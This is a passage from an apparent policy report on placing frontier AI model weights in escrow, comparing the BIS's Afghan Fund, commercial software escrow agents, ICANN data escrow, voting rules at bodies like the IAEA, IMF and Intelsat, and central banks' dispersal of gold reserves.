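By September 2023 the Fund had paid its running costs but had paid out nothing to help Afghans. The US Treasury and State Department would not support returning money to Afghanistan's central bank until it was free of political influence, had proper controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and accepted outside monitoring and a further assessment. Reuters' *Audit fails to win U.S. backing* (July 2023) reported that an American-funded audit of the central bank had not changed the Treasury's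 position.

These concerns are serious, since Taliban leaders under American and UN sanctions held the bank's three top posts. But SIGAR questioned what freedom from political influence could mean in such a bank, and suggested that Congress require more detailed criteria. A trustee can keep refusing indefinitely if nobody can measure whether a condition has been met.

In June 2025 the trustees of the Afghan Fund planned to meet again that autumn (Afghan Fund, 2025), but they did not meet until June 2026. At that meeting, almost four years after the Fund began, they approved the last two parts of their internal controls, a policy on payments and another on conflicts of interest (Afghan Fund, 2026). The Fund had $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up from $3.94 billion a year earlier. The increase of about 4.3% is roughly what interest alone would have produced, so the trustees probably made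 no large payment that year.

Niland (2026), in *Do Afghan lives matter?*, urged the Fund to finally recapitalise the central bank. In November the Taliban's economy minister was still asking the United Nations to help free the reserves (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves*, 2026). The other half is still frozen in the United States, where families of September 11 victims and other plaintiffs have claimed it. In October thirty American states asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Ariana News, *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims*, 2026).

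The BIS appears to have done its own job well, and the money is safe. Ahady told SIGAR in 2023 that preserving the assets was a large part of the Fund's objective. That is a reasonable defence for money, since the Fund has grown by about 17% while its trustees waited, but a frontier model deposited in September 2022 would be worthless by now. An escrow of weights could copy the Fund's separation of storage, which the BIS handles, from decisions about use, which a board makes. But it should not copy the unanimity rule, which gives the depositor's government a veto, or leave the board free to decide that no event ever justifies release.

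### Russia and mBridge

The BIS no longer treats obedience to the account holder as its only duty. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings. It had already said it would not let anyone use it to get around sanctions. Many people will think this a better response to an invasion than in 1939, when the BIS carried out the invader's order. But the two cases together are awkward for a custodian, because a central bank can't easily predict how the BIS would treat it in the next war. Russia would hardly accept the BIS as custodian now, and China would have much the same doubts about it as about Switzerland.

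The BIS has also left a joint project with China. The project, mBridge, is a shared ledger on which central banks can pay one another directly in digital currencies, without using dollar accounts at commercial banks. The BIS developed it with the monetary authorities of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, announced that the BIS was withdrawing. About a week earlier, Russia had promoted payment systems that avoid the dollar at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies.

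Carstens said mBridge was mature enough for its partners to continue alone. He denied that the BIS was leaving for political reasons or that the project had been built for the BRICS countries. mBridge had reached a working version that year. Given the timing, politics probably at least hastened the decision, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

The partners could carry on because they already had the technology. If a weight custodian resigned while it held the only copy or the only key, the beneficiaries would have no usable weights. The agreement should therefore require the custodian to stay until it has handed the deposit to a successor that all parties, including the depositor's government, approved at the start.

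## Custody by contract: commercial escrow agents

An ordinary account lets the depositor take everything back, so the BIS would need a special contract before it could hold weights for two parties. Commercial escrow agents already sell such contracts. The business began in the 1980s, according to *Software Escrow* (2024) by Ryan and Sweet, who both work for the agent SES Secure. For example, a company that runs its payroll on a small supplier's program wants to keep the program running if the supplier goes bankrupt. While the supplier is still in business, it doesn't want to give away its source code, the text from which programmers build the program. An agent therefore holds the code under a contract that all three sign.

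### How the contract works

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), offered to American customers, sets out how a deposit is released. The beneficiary sends the agent a sworn or notarised declaration that the supplier has gone bankrupt, stopped supporting the product or otherwise defaulted. The agent forwards it to the supplier, who has ten business days to object. If no objection arrives, the agent releases the deposit within the next ten business days. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until both sides agree or an arbitrator rules on the written evidence. The agent has no duty to check either side's declarations, and it can stay neutral because it decides so little.

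Under the template, the depositor cannot end the agreement without the beneficiary's written consent, which rules out a forced recall. But the agent may resign for any reason on 60 days' notice. It then offers to return the deposit to the depositor, and after another 60 days it may destroy whatever the depositor hasn't collected. A government that wanted the weights removed from escrow could therefore press the agent to resign instead of pressing the depositor.

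### What agents check

Escode, a Manchester company that calls itself the world's leading escrow provider, sells several levels of checks on deposited software. In the simplest, staff confirm that the files open and contain no viruses, according to Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026). In a full build, an engineer tries to build a working program from the source code. Escode can also simulate the supplier's failure and restore an online service from the deposit, or review whether an outside developer could maintain the software from the instructions alone. These checks cost from £1,500 to more than £15,000, and storage costs £1,400 to £1,850 a year.

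Customers have good reason to pay for checks on a deposit as well as storage. According to Escode's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report*, more than 76% of the deposits sent to the American company Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete, and the developers had to supply more material before anyone could build the software. The figure is old and comes from a business that sells these checks, and customers may have sent in the deposits they already doubted. But even half that rate would be alarming for a state that opened its deposit only after a cutoff, when the developer could no longer help.

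Escrow agents don't guarantee that a deposit they have tested will work. NCC Group, the British security company that then owned Escode, warned customers in its *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018) that a test report did not guarantee that anyone could make a working program from the deposit. Any serious test of software, like one of a model, also requires the agent to open the file.

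### A trustee that can be sold

The escrow market is small. Escode claims in *Software Escrow* to have 14,000 customers in more than 135 countries, but its revenue was only £66.5 million in the year to September 2025.

Part of Escode used to belong to Iron Mountain, whose escrow business had revenue of $32.9 million in 2020, according to CIR Magazine's *Iron Mountain to sell IPM business to NCC Group*. NCC Group (2021) announced in June 2021 that it had bought the business for £156 million. In April 2025 NCC put its whole escrow division under review, and several private equity firms competed to buy it, as Sharecast News (2026) reported. TDR Capital won with a price of £275 million, according to NCC Group's *NCC announces Sale of Escode Business* (2026). The sale closed on 29 May 2026. A customer that signed with Iron Mountain in the spring of 2021 was therefore dealing with the business's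 third owner five years later, without ever having chosen a new agent.

TDR bought the companies that had signed the contracts, so the contracts could continue unchanged. The sale needed approval from antitrust and other regulators, but NCC mentioned no need for customers' consent. Under Escrow London's template, the depositor and the beneficiary need the agent's consent to transfer their side of the contract, but the agent doesn't need theirs. The beneficiary can claim the deposit if the depositor sells its software to a company that won't continue the escrow, but gains no new right if someone buys the agent.

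The sale of an escrow agent rarely matters for payroll software, because the new owner has paid for the customers' goodwill and wants to keep it. An agent holding frontier weights would attract a different kind of buyer. The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend, and Escode sold for well under half of that. A government could finance such a purchase through an investment fund. Regulators might block it, and ownership wouldn't give the buyer a legal right to open the deposits. But the new owner would appoint the managers, who choose the guards and the suppliers.

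Even a sale made for ordinary commercial reasons can bring more outsiders into an escrow agent's business. Under the terms in NCC Group's *Completion of the sale of Escode* (2026), NCC will provide Escode with IT support, personnel services and accounting for a year, and possibly IT support for another six months. This doesn't necessarily give NCC's technicians access to the vault, but a depositor would have to check. A contract for weights should let the depositor and the beneficiary veto any change in the agent's ownership, or move the deposit to a pre-approved successor before a sale closes.

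### What firms offer for AI

Several agents now advertise escrow for AI. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month for one application. The firm copies the customer's material into its vault every day and checks for missing files every month. For $1,019 a month, it also does up to four test rebuilds a year, which would be enough for quarterly updates. Escode lists model weights and chip requirements among the things a deposit should contain. A company in Madrid also takes AI models, according to *Registrasoft*, its entry in CodeX TechIndex, a Stanford directory of legal technology firms.

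Most of these services protect what a customer has built around someone else's model. Codekeeper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the platforms it covers, but tells customers they can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. They can deposit their own instructions, settings and data, and any modified versions of a model that they own. For an application built on another company's model, Escode suggests depositing the access keys to that model. Such a key would have been useless in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the service off.

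No escrow agent appears to have announced that it holds the weights of a frontier model. The usual release conditions also do not fit a cutoff by a government. Escode's list covers bankruptcy, the end of support, breach of contract, a change of ownership and failure to update the deposit. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* recommends adding steep price rises and the withdrawal of a model. A government order might count as an end of support, but the contract should name it. Escode's condition on updates is more encouraging, since it suggests that some software suppliers accept losing control of their code if they let the deposit go out of date. An AI company would have far more to lose by agreeing to such a condition.

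The way these firms collect deposits is also poorly suited to frontier weights. A daily copy over the internet keeps the escrowed version of ordinary software up to date, but it requires a permanent connection to the vault, which a closed vault is meant to avoid. Codekeeper is certified under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, but this is weak evidence that it could stop a determined intelligence service. An agent that accepted frontier weights would have to build a separate vault and take delivery by courier.

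### The deposits behind domain names

The internet's address system provides the best example of commercial escrow in the public interest. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. If a registry failed and its list was lost, nobody could be sure who owned which address. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, therefore requires registries by contract to deposit their registration data with an agent it has approved, as its *Registry Data Escrow* explains.

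Registries send a full copy of their data every week and the changes every day, encrypted and signed, according to ADG, a company that runs registries for clients. The agent checks that each deposit is complete and in the right format, and notifies ICANN daily. According to ICANN's *Registry Outreach Contractual Compliance*, the registry also sends ICANN its own report that it has inspected the deposit. ICANN can compare the two reports, so it should learn of a missed deposit within a day or so. A weight escrow could use the same double reporting even with only quarterly updates.

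ICANN has also shown that it can replace an agent. Registrars have a parallel escrow programme, and NCC Group used to hold data for many of them. In July 2023 NCC stopped taking new registrars, and DENIC Services, a German company, became ICANN's only designated agent for them. NCC ended its service on 1 November 2024, according to ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program*. Registrars had more than fifteen months to move, compared with the 60 days in Escrow London's template. DENIC Services belongs to the cooperative that runs Germany's .de domain, and a cooperative would probably be harder to acquire than a company with a single owner.

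There is little public evidence of how well the deposits work in an emergency. ICANN's *Data Escrow Report* (2007) acknowledged that no ICANN document defined their purpose, but suggested that they could keep a failed registry running until a successor took over. In December 2017, after the operator of the wedding domain .wed failed, ICANN put the British registry Nominet in emergency charge of it. The deposits are meant for this kind of event, but .wed had very few names, so it was an easy test.

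ICANN has an easier job than a weight custodian would. An agent can check a list of names by computer without building anything, and a leaked list would do much less harm than a leaked model. ICANN can also compel deposits, because a registry that refuses breaks the contract that lets it run its domain. AI companies need no such contract, but governments could perhaps create similar pressure by buying AI services only from companies that make deposits.

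### The case for a private agent

A state that wants a custodian soon might prefer a commercial escrow firm to an international agency. Such firms already exist, and testing software is part of their business. They have no foreign policy to pursue, and their customers can sue them.

Commercial escrow agents are quick to hire. NCC Group's terms allow 30 days to agree a contract and another 30 to sign it, whereas the uranium bank in Kazakhstan took thirteen years to set up. But getting the deposit released can be slow. Under Escrow London's template, a support failure counts as a default only if the supplier hasn't fixed it within ten business days of a written complaint. The depositor then has ten more business days to object, and the agent has another ten to hand over the deposit. A beneficiary could therefore wait six weeks even if nobody disputed its claim, more than twice as long as the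 June 2026 cutoff lasted. States could negotiate shorter periods, though the depositor would want time to answer a false claim.

The firms have technical skill, but it is untested on frontier models. Their engineers know how to find a missing file or rebuild a program from poor instructions, which few international civil servants can do, but the rebuilds they advertise are of business applications. Renting a server that can barely run Kimi K3 would cost about $9,000 a week at November's prices, so the cost of chips need not stop an escrow agent from running a test. The agent would more likely struggle to hire people who understood the model, as would an international agency.

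Liability is a much weaker reason to use a commercial escrow agent than it seems, because agents cap it in their contracts. NCC Group limited its liability to £2.5 million and excluded indirect losses and lost profits. Some other NCC contracts set the limit at £500,000, according to Law Insider's *NCC's Liability*. Escrow London limits its liability to one year's fees, which would be less than £2,000 if it charged what Escode does for storage.

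No company has published a value for its frontier weights, but the cost of training gives a rough minimum. NCC's £2.5 million limit is about 4% of the reported cost of training GPT-4 and less than 2% of Gemini Ultra's. Both models date from 2023, and their successors have probably cost much more. Even without the limit, the agent couldn't pay for such a loss. Escode had assets of £198.0 million in September 2025, but £110.2 million of that was goodwill, which represents things like reputation and would vanish after a major theft. Subtracting goodwill and debts of £39.8 million leaves about £48 million. Insurance might cover more, but no amount of money would retrieve the model or compensate strangers attacked with it.

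A company is easier to sue than an international agency with legal immunity, but fear of losing customers probably gives an escrow agent a stronger reason to be careful than fear of a lawsuit. An escrow firm caught betraying a depositor has no other business to fall back on, whereas Switzerland could survive the Crypto AG scandal because it has much else to sell. The fear of losing customers works only if outsiders would learn of the betrayal, and a firm may think it can explain away one that its own government ordered.

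### Could a firm refuse its own government?

A company may be indifferent to politics, but it has to obey the law wherever it operates. Escode provides escrow in more than 17 jurisdictions, and in each of them a court or ministry has some power over it.

The standard contracts are written on the assumption that the agent will obey the law. If a new law makes a release illegal, Escrow London's duties are suspended until the law permits it again. NCC Group's terms for testing went further, giving it no duty to hold, test or release anything if doing so might breach export controls, and no duty to apply for a licence. Its customers also had to promise that they did not expect their material to fall under such controls. After June 2026, an American AI company could hardly make that promise about its best model.

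Agents don't promise to resist in court either. Escrow London has no duty to bring a lawsuit or to defend one that might cost it money. If anyone threatens to sue, it may hand the deposit to the clerk of a court and leave the parties to argue there. That is sensible for payroll software, but for a frontier model it could mean giving the weights to a court office with no special security, in the same country that ordered the cutoff.

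There seems to be no public case of an escrow agent defying its own government over a deposit. Anthropic had far more money and its own product at stake, yet it obeyed the June order within hours. A firm that earns a few thousand pounds a year from a contract has little reason to be braver. States could pay it much more, but a larger fee wouldn't protect its directors from prosecution.

A beneficiary should therefore look for an agent whose government is unlikely to object to the release. For an American model, that rules out American agents and probably any agent with an American parent company or large operations in America. A European firm would still have to obey European courts, and American sanctions could cut it off from its bank. Under Escrow London's template, the agent can refuse to release the deposit until it has received its fees, so even a small payment problem could delay the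 release.

### Storing while another body decides

Many of these problems shrink if the firm only stores the deposit. Under the registrar contract that ICANN (2017) published, the agent releases the data by delivering it to ICANN or someone ICANN names. The agent doesn't have to weigh a customer's complaint against a registrar's denial.

For weights, a separate body could decide whether a cutoff had occurred and send the escrow agent a signed order to deliver. The agent could then act the same day, because it would not need a declaration from the beneficiary or give the depositor a chance to object. If someone else kept the decryption key, even a hostile buyer of the agent would gain little, and the agent's low limit on liability would matter less, at least for theft. The agent could still help with testing on isolated machines, under the separate body's supervision.

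The usual contract would need several changes. The agent should give at least a year's notice before it resigns, and pass the deposit to an approved successor instead of returning it to the depositor. Because almost any release might breach some country's export law, the agent should be allowed to withhold the deposit only when a binding order from a court or government in its own country forbids delivery. It should also give up the right to leave the deposit with a court whenever someone threatens to sue.

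These terms would make a private firm a reasonable choice to store the weights, and states could hire one within months while they negotiated any more ambitious arrangement. The terms would not help if the firm's own government forbade it to deliver the weights.

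## Control of the custodian: seats, votes and legitimacy

If a private firm only stores the weights and a separate body decides whether to release them, states have to agree on who sits on that body and how its members vote. An international agency or a foundation would need similar rules. At the Afghan Fund, which is a foundation, any one of the four trustees can block a payment.

### Whose acceptance matters

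A custodian has legitimacy if others accept its right to decide, even when a decision goes against them. For example, a company that accepts the custodian's authority will still deliver its next update after losing a ruling.

Depositors have the most bargaining power at the start, because the custodian has nothing to hold until they deposit weights. They will want a veto over releases, for themselves or at least for their government. Beneficiaries will not want depositors to have a veto, because beneficiaries would then be as dependent on them as before. The acceptance of states outside the arrangement matters too. Someone could use a released model to attack their software, and some will have a rival among the beneficiaries. Outside states can also threaten an institution. For example, the sanctions that threaten the International Criminal Court come from a country that never joined it.

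Rules that satisfy one group can drive another away. In 1956 twelve countries met in Washington to draft the IAEA's Statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiation from the agency's archives. Belgium, then a major producer of raw nuclear material, argued that producers were entitled to board seats because the agency could not exist without them. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. An AI company could make Belgium's argument today, and a country with no frontier models could make India's. Giving outside states a vote would reassure them, but an American company would be very unlikely to deposit its best model with a body in which Russia had a vote.

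### Votes and power

Negotiators tend to argue about voting weight, the number of votes each member gets. Voting power is a member's ability to change the result. A common measure of power is the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's vote turns a losing side into a winning one.

In this example, four members, A, B, C and D, have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 6. The table lists every group that can win, and the members without whom each group would have fewer than 6 votes.

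| Winning group | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | none |

A appears five times in the last column, B and C three times each, and D once. Dividing by the total of twelve entries gives their shares of power as 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B and C have equal power, although B has three votes and C has two.

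If the members raise the threshold from 6 to 7, A and C can no longer win together, and nor can B, C and D. The shares of power become 5/10 for A, 3/10 for B, and 1/10 each for C and D. C loses more than half its power, though it has the same number of votes, and A gains a veto because the others have only 6 votes between them.

A member can have a vote but no power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg in the early Council of what became the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each had an even number.

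Petróczy applies the index to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where richer countries have more votes. The United States has 16.49% of the votes. For ordinary decisions, which need half the votes, it has 23.26% of the power. For some of the most important decisions, which need 85%, its share of the power drops to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's.

The second result arises because the index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. An 85% majority is so hard to assemble that nearly every one includes all the large members and would fail if any of them left. In practice, though, only the United States can block an 85% decision alone, because the other 190 members have just 83.51% of the votes. Japan would need allies with almost another 9%. The index is good at identifying votes that give their holder no power, but anyone drafting rules for a custodian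 should also list which members can block a release alone.

A different threshold can bring members' voting power closer to their voting weight. Petróczy finds the best match at about 58%, where the American share of power would be 16.94%. But only about 26% of possible combinations of members could then pass a decision, compared with roughly half under a simple majority. If a custodian needs a vote to release the model weights, a higher threshold also makes wrongful withholding more likely.

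### How existing boards share control

The IAEA gives each of its 35 governors one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, so members compete for seats. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced member of any region those ten leave out, currently 13 in total. All the member states elect the other 22 by region for two-year terms. Iran has complained that designation gives the technologically advanced countries a "self-perpetuating" place on the board. Those countries could reply that a nuclear agency needs their knowledge and cooperation.

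Some members cannot stand for election because each regional group decides whom to admit, and twelve members still have no group. Kazakhstan, which hosts the agency's uranium bank, spent more than three decades outside any group. In 2025 it announced it would run anyway, for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to take. Mayhew recounts that diplomats then struck a deal on the conference floor, and the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan.

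In 1999 the members approved an expansion of the board to 43 seats, but it is still not in force, as IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains. Two thirds of the members must accept it first. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. The threshold was 96 in 2007 and has risen because the agency keeps gaining members. The members must also approve a list that assigns every state to a region, and some diplomats told Mayhew that the list would be too sensitive for even a draft to exist.

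The board of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has changed more. Until 2019 it had up to 21 seats. The central bank governors of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States sat on it automatically, and each could appoint a compatriot (BIS 2017), so those six countries could fill 12 seats, a majority. They now fill at most 7 of 18, because the six governors share one extra appointment and the other eleven directors are elected governors, according to the BIS. The change first needed the consent of six founding governments, including Switzerland's but not the United States', according to Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity*.

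China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia now have governors on the BIS board, but no African country does. Two of the 18 directors are American, so the United States could not outvote the rest on whether to release the weights. The board would still be an odd choice to judge whether an AI service had failed, since its members specialize in banking.

At the IMF, the countries that would lose the most from voting reform can block it. Changing the formula that allocates votes requires 85% of the vote, which gives the United States and Europe a veto, according to Boston University (2025). If the Fund strictly applied its present formula, the American share would fall to 13.99%, too little to block an 85% decision alone, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. Boston University sees no chance of this in current negotiations. The G-24, a group of developing countries, has warned that their underrepresentation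 undermines the Fund's legitimacy.

Even reforms that the IMF's members have approved can stall in a national parliament. In 2023 members agreed to raise their financial contributions by 50%, but in April 2026 the Fund was still waiting for the US Congress, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). At the World Bank, Vestergaarde and Wade explain, any shareholder can veto a reduction of its own voting share when the bank raises capital.

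### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, reduced the voting share of its largest member, the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain. The United States was far ahead in the technology and wanted an agreement quickly. Its allies accepted interim terms that gave it 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later, when the Europeans expected to be in a stronger position.

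The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Under the treaty, published by the United Nations, each member's investment share was based on its share of the system's traffic, and its board votes were based on its investment share. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, so other countries gained influence as they sent more traffic, without a new negotiation. By March 1994 the American investment share had fallen to 20.2%, still the largest of any member, according to the *Form 10-K* (1994) of COMSAT, the private company that represented the United States in Intelsat.

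A weight custodian has good reason to copy the automatic adjustment, because the leading AI company of one year may not lead the next. It could not base votes on use, since a deposit that works as intended may go unused for years. Basing them on financial contributions would let the richest members buy control. It might be better to tie a depositor's votes to the age of its latest deposit, so that a company that stopped sending updates would gradually lose votes. That would also give depositors a small reason to send updates on schedule.

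### Forethought's 52 percent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A group of democracies would build it together. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. It covers a project that builds models, not an escrow, but it is one of the few plans with voting rules for releasing weights.

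Only countries could vote, and their votes would depend on how much they owned. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals.

Most questions would need only a simple majority, and the United States would have enough votes to decide them alone. On the Banzhaf index it would have all the voting power, and their votes would give the other members none. Forethought accepts this to secure American participation, and argues that the likely alternative is a project the United States controls completely.

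Releasing a model's weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The IMF has a similar double test. Amending its founding treaty requires three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. If every share in the AI project carried a vote, the United States could block any release, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes. It could not order a release alone, because it would need almost 15 more percentage points and the agreement of five other founders. All nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed.

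The limit on American power is weaker than it looks, because shares held by companies and individuals carry no votes. If they bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77% of shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of those, more than two thirds. Private buyers would need to hold only 22% for the United States to reach that threshold. The founders' agreement would then be the only condition stopping it from releasing weights alone, and the draft treaty in the appendix leaves that condition out. The omission may be an oversight, but under that draft, whether the United States could release weights alone would depend on whether the threshold counts all shares or only those with votes.

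For a state worried about an American cutoff, the veto is a worse problem than the majority because the government most likely to cause the emergency could also block the release. Forethought would divide the encrypted weights among the founders as a further check on the United States, but dividing them would not allow a release that the voting rules forbid.

### What happens when the vote fails

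A veto stops the board from acting, so its effect depends on what the custodian does when the board takes no action. A veto protects the depositor if the custodian holds the weights until the board votes to release them, but it protects the beneficiary if the custodian must release the weights by a deadline unless the board votes to stop the release.

If the seats and votes stayed at Forethought's numbers but the weights were released unless two thirds of the votes and six founders objected, the United States could no longer prevent a release alone. It would have to persuade at least five other founders to object and, if every share had a vote, win almost another 15% of the votes. Four founders who wanted the release could guarantee it.

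Releasing the weights by default when the custodian is deadlocked could let a beneficiary make a false claim and rely on a few friends to block a decision, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards. If a wrongful release would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful withholding, a deadlocked custodian should release only when the claim is more than 90% likely to be valid. A claim based on a public shutdown like the one Anthropic announced in June 2026 could easily meet that standard, but one that depends on whether another model is an adequate substitute probably would not. The agreement could therefore make release the default once independent monitors confirm that a service has stopped for the agreed period, and withholding the default in every other dispute.

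Forethought describes a softer rule from Intelsat's early years. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them, and the United States still needed allies. An escrow could also lower its threshold for release after a delay, but the delay would have to be days, because a beneficiary could not wait two months.

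A custodian that can run the model could do better by answering the beneficiary's requests while the board argued over the claim, and stopping if the claim turned out to be false. This would maintain the beneficiary's service without revealing the depositor's secret. The custodian would need a data centre, and the depositor's government would still object to the service, but the custodian could correct a mistake.

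Attendance rules can create unintended vetoes. The IAEA's board cannot decide anything unless two thirds of its governors are present, so twelve of the 35 could block a vote by staying away. Abstentions can let a minority decide, as in 2002, when members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, with the votes of fewer than half of those taking part. An escrow agreement should state whether a member that abstains or is absent counts for release, against it or not at all.

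### Who should have a seat

Depositors have a fair claim to a say in security, since they would suffer most from a theft. But if they had votes, they would also be judging complaints about their own conduct. A company's representative may also not be free to vote as the company wishes. COMSAT was privately owned, but the US government instructed COMSAT's representatives at Intelsat on matters affecting foreign policy. Under the IAEA's Statute, states that supply nuclear material can agree terms with the agency but cannot choose which project uses the material. A similar compromise would let a depositor help set the rules for guarding its model but give it no vote on whether to release it.

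Beneficiaries would make sure that the custodian took a cutoff seriously. But a state has an interest in approving another's doubtful claim if it may want the favour returned. Barring the claimant from voting would not solve this, because the other beneficiaries could still vote. They might also greatly outnumber the depositors, since few countries have frontier AI companies.

Giving the two sides equal voting strength would address the difference in numbers. The World Bank's guarantee agency, MIGA, adds "parity votes" that equalise the power of two categories of members whatever their capital, according to Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). In an escrow, equal sides would often deadlock, so the board would need neutral members or a clear default for tied votes.

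Neutral members could break ties with very few votes. On a board with four depositor votes, four beneficiary votes and one neutral vote, any two of the three groups form a majority, so each group has a third of the power if all three vote as blocs. When depositors and beneficiaries disagree, the neutral member decides alone, which makes it an obvious target for threats and bribes. States would also disagree about who was neutral. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted to divide the IAEA's board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never formally proposed this. Russia's refusal to treat Switzerland as neutral suggests that states would find it no easier to agree on the labels today.

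Independent experts could judge whether a service had stopped or a substitute was good enough. However, many of the best-qualified people have worked for a depositor or hope to, and states may not accept such an important decision from people who answer to nobody. Appointing people in a personal capacity does not make them independent either. *Risk.net*'s report *BIS elects new members to the board of directors* quotes the BIS's statement that directors are elected "in a personal capacity", but all three new directors it names were running central banks at the time.

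Outside states could attend as observers without a vote. After its 1961 election left African countries without an elected seat, the IAEA invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part in the board's work in this way. Some governors objected to this as "second-class membership". Outside states would have a better reason to accept observer status in an escrow if the custodian also had to warn them of a theft or a release.

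The release decision is probably best left to a small panel rather than the full board. States could sit on the board, which would approve the budget, the auditors and the general rules, while a panel of five would decide whether the release condition has occurred. Depositors and beneficiaries would each have to approve all five panellists in advance, so either side could block an appointment. Three votes would settle a claim, and neither side could veto the result.

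Either side could still paralyse the panel by refusing to approve replacements. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which had too few members to hear new cases after December 2019. Panellists should therefore stay in office until their successors take over, and substitutes should be approved in advance in case a panellist dies or resigns.

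## Dispersal: how central banks spread their gold

Even a panel that both sides trust cannot deliver a model if the only vault is in a country that forbids its release. Central banks run a similar risk with gold they keep abroad, and many limit it by dispersal, using several custodians so that no single one can withhold or lose everything. Repatriation, or taking the gold home, removes the foreign custodian but can leave the owner with most of its gold in one place.

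A central bank can disperse its gold or bring it home, because it owns the gold and may ask for it at any time. An escrow can copy only the dispersal. A beneficiary that could take the weights whenever it liked would not need a custodian, and few depositors would agree to that.

### Why central banks keep gold abroad

Some of the gold is abroad because of past wars. OMFIF's *Central banks are turning back to gold* reports that countries shipped large amounts to the United States and Britain around the two world wars, and that much of it is still there. Germany acquired its foreign holdings after 1945, when it ran trade surpluses and converted them into gold under the Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar. The gold stayed where it was when the system collapsed in the early 1970s (Euronews, 2026).

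The best current reason to keep gold abroad is trade. London has the world's largest gold market, and a central bank with gold at the Bank of England can sell it without moving it, because the Bank only has to change its records. The Czechoslovak gold changed accounts that way in 1939, in a single day. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that anyone who wants to trade gold "really" needs to have it in London (quoted in the Yarrawonga Chronicle). According to *Gold in Central Bank Reserves*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Mak and Vaccaro-Grange, 2026), gold at home is better protected from foreign interference, but its owner can hardly use it at short notice.

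Habit also influences where central banks keep their gold. *The custody question* (OMFIF, 2026) suggests that reserve managers follow the usual practice partly because, if it turns out to be wrong, they won't be alone in their mistake. Its author, Steven Feldman, runs a precious-metals platform and would benefit if central banks tried private vaults. His explanation is still plausible, and he admits that his proposal has little public precedent.

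Escrowed weights don't need to be stored near a market, since nobody plans to sell the backup copy. States can therefore choose vault locations based only on security and politics.

### Who has moved gold, and where

Between 2013 and 2017 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, brought home 300 tonnes of gold from New York and 374 tonnes from Paris. It said it was leaving Paris because France and Germany share the euro. The shipments cost about €7.7 million, according to The Local's *Germany brings all its gold back from Paris to quell conspiracy theories* (2017). The Bundesbank (2017) inspected all the bars on arrival and found nothing wrong.

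This repatriation left the gold less dispersed. It had been held in four cities, with about 45% in New York. Afterwards Paris held none, and Frankfurt held just over half. At the end of 2025, the Bundesbank had 1,710 tonnes in Frankfurt, 1,236 in New York and 404 in London.

Germany's gold in New York has become a political issue. In January 2026, Emanuel Mönch, a former head of research at the Bundesbank, called it risky to store so much in the United States and advised the bank to consider bringing it home (Kitco News, 2026). The German Taxpayers' Association agreed, and in March the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a motion on the subject. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, has no doubts about the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank stores an estimated 6,331 tonnes for more than thirty foreign central banks, according to *German politicians fret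 over gold reserves held in the US*. The Bundesbank argues that the United States would harm itself if it shook financial markets' confidence (Ma, 2026, *Europe sent its gold to the U.S. for safe keeping*).

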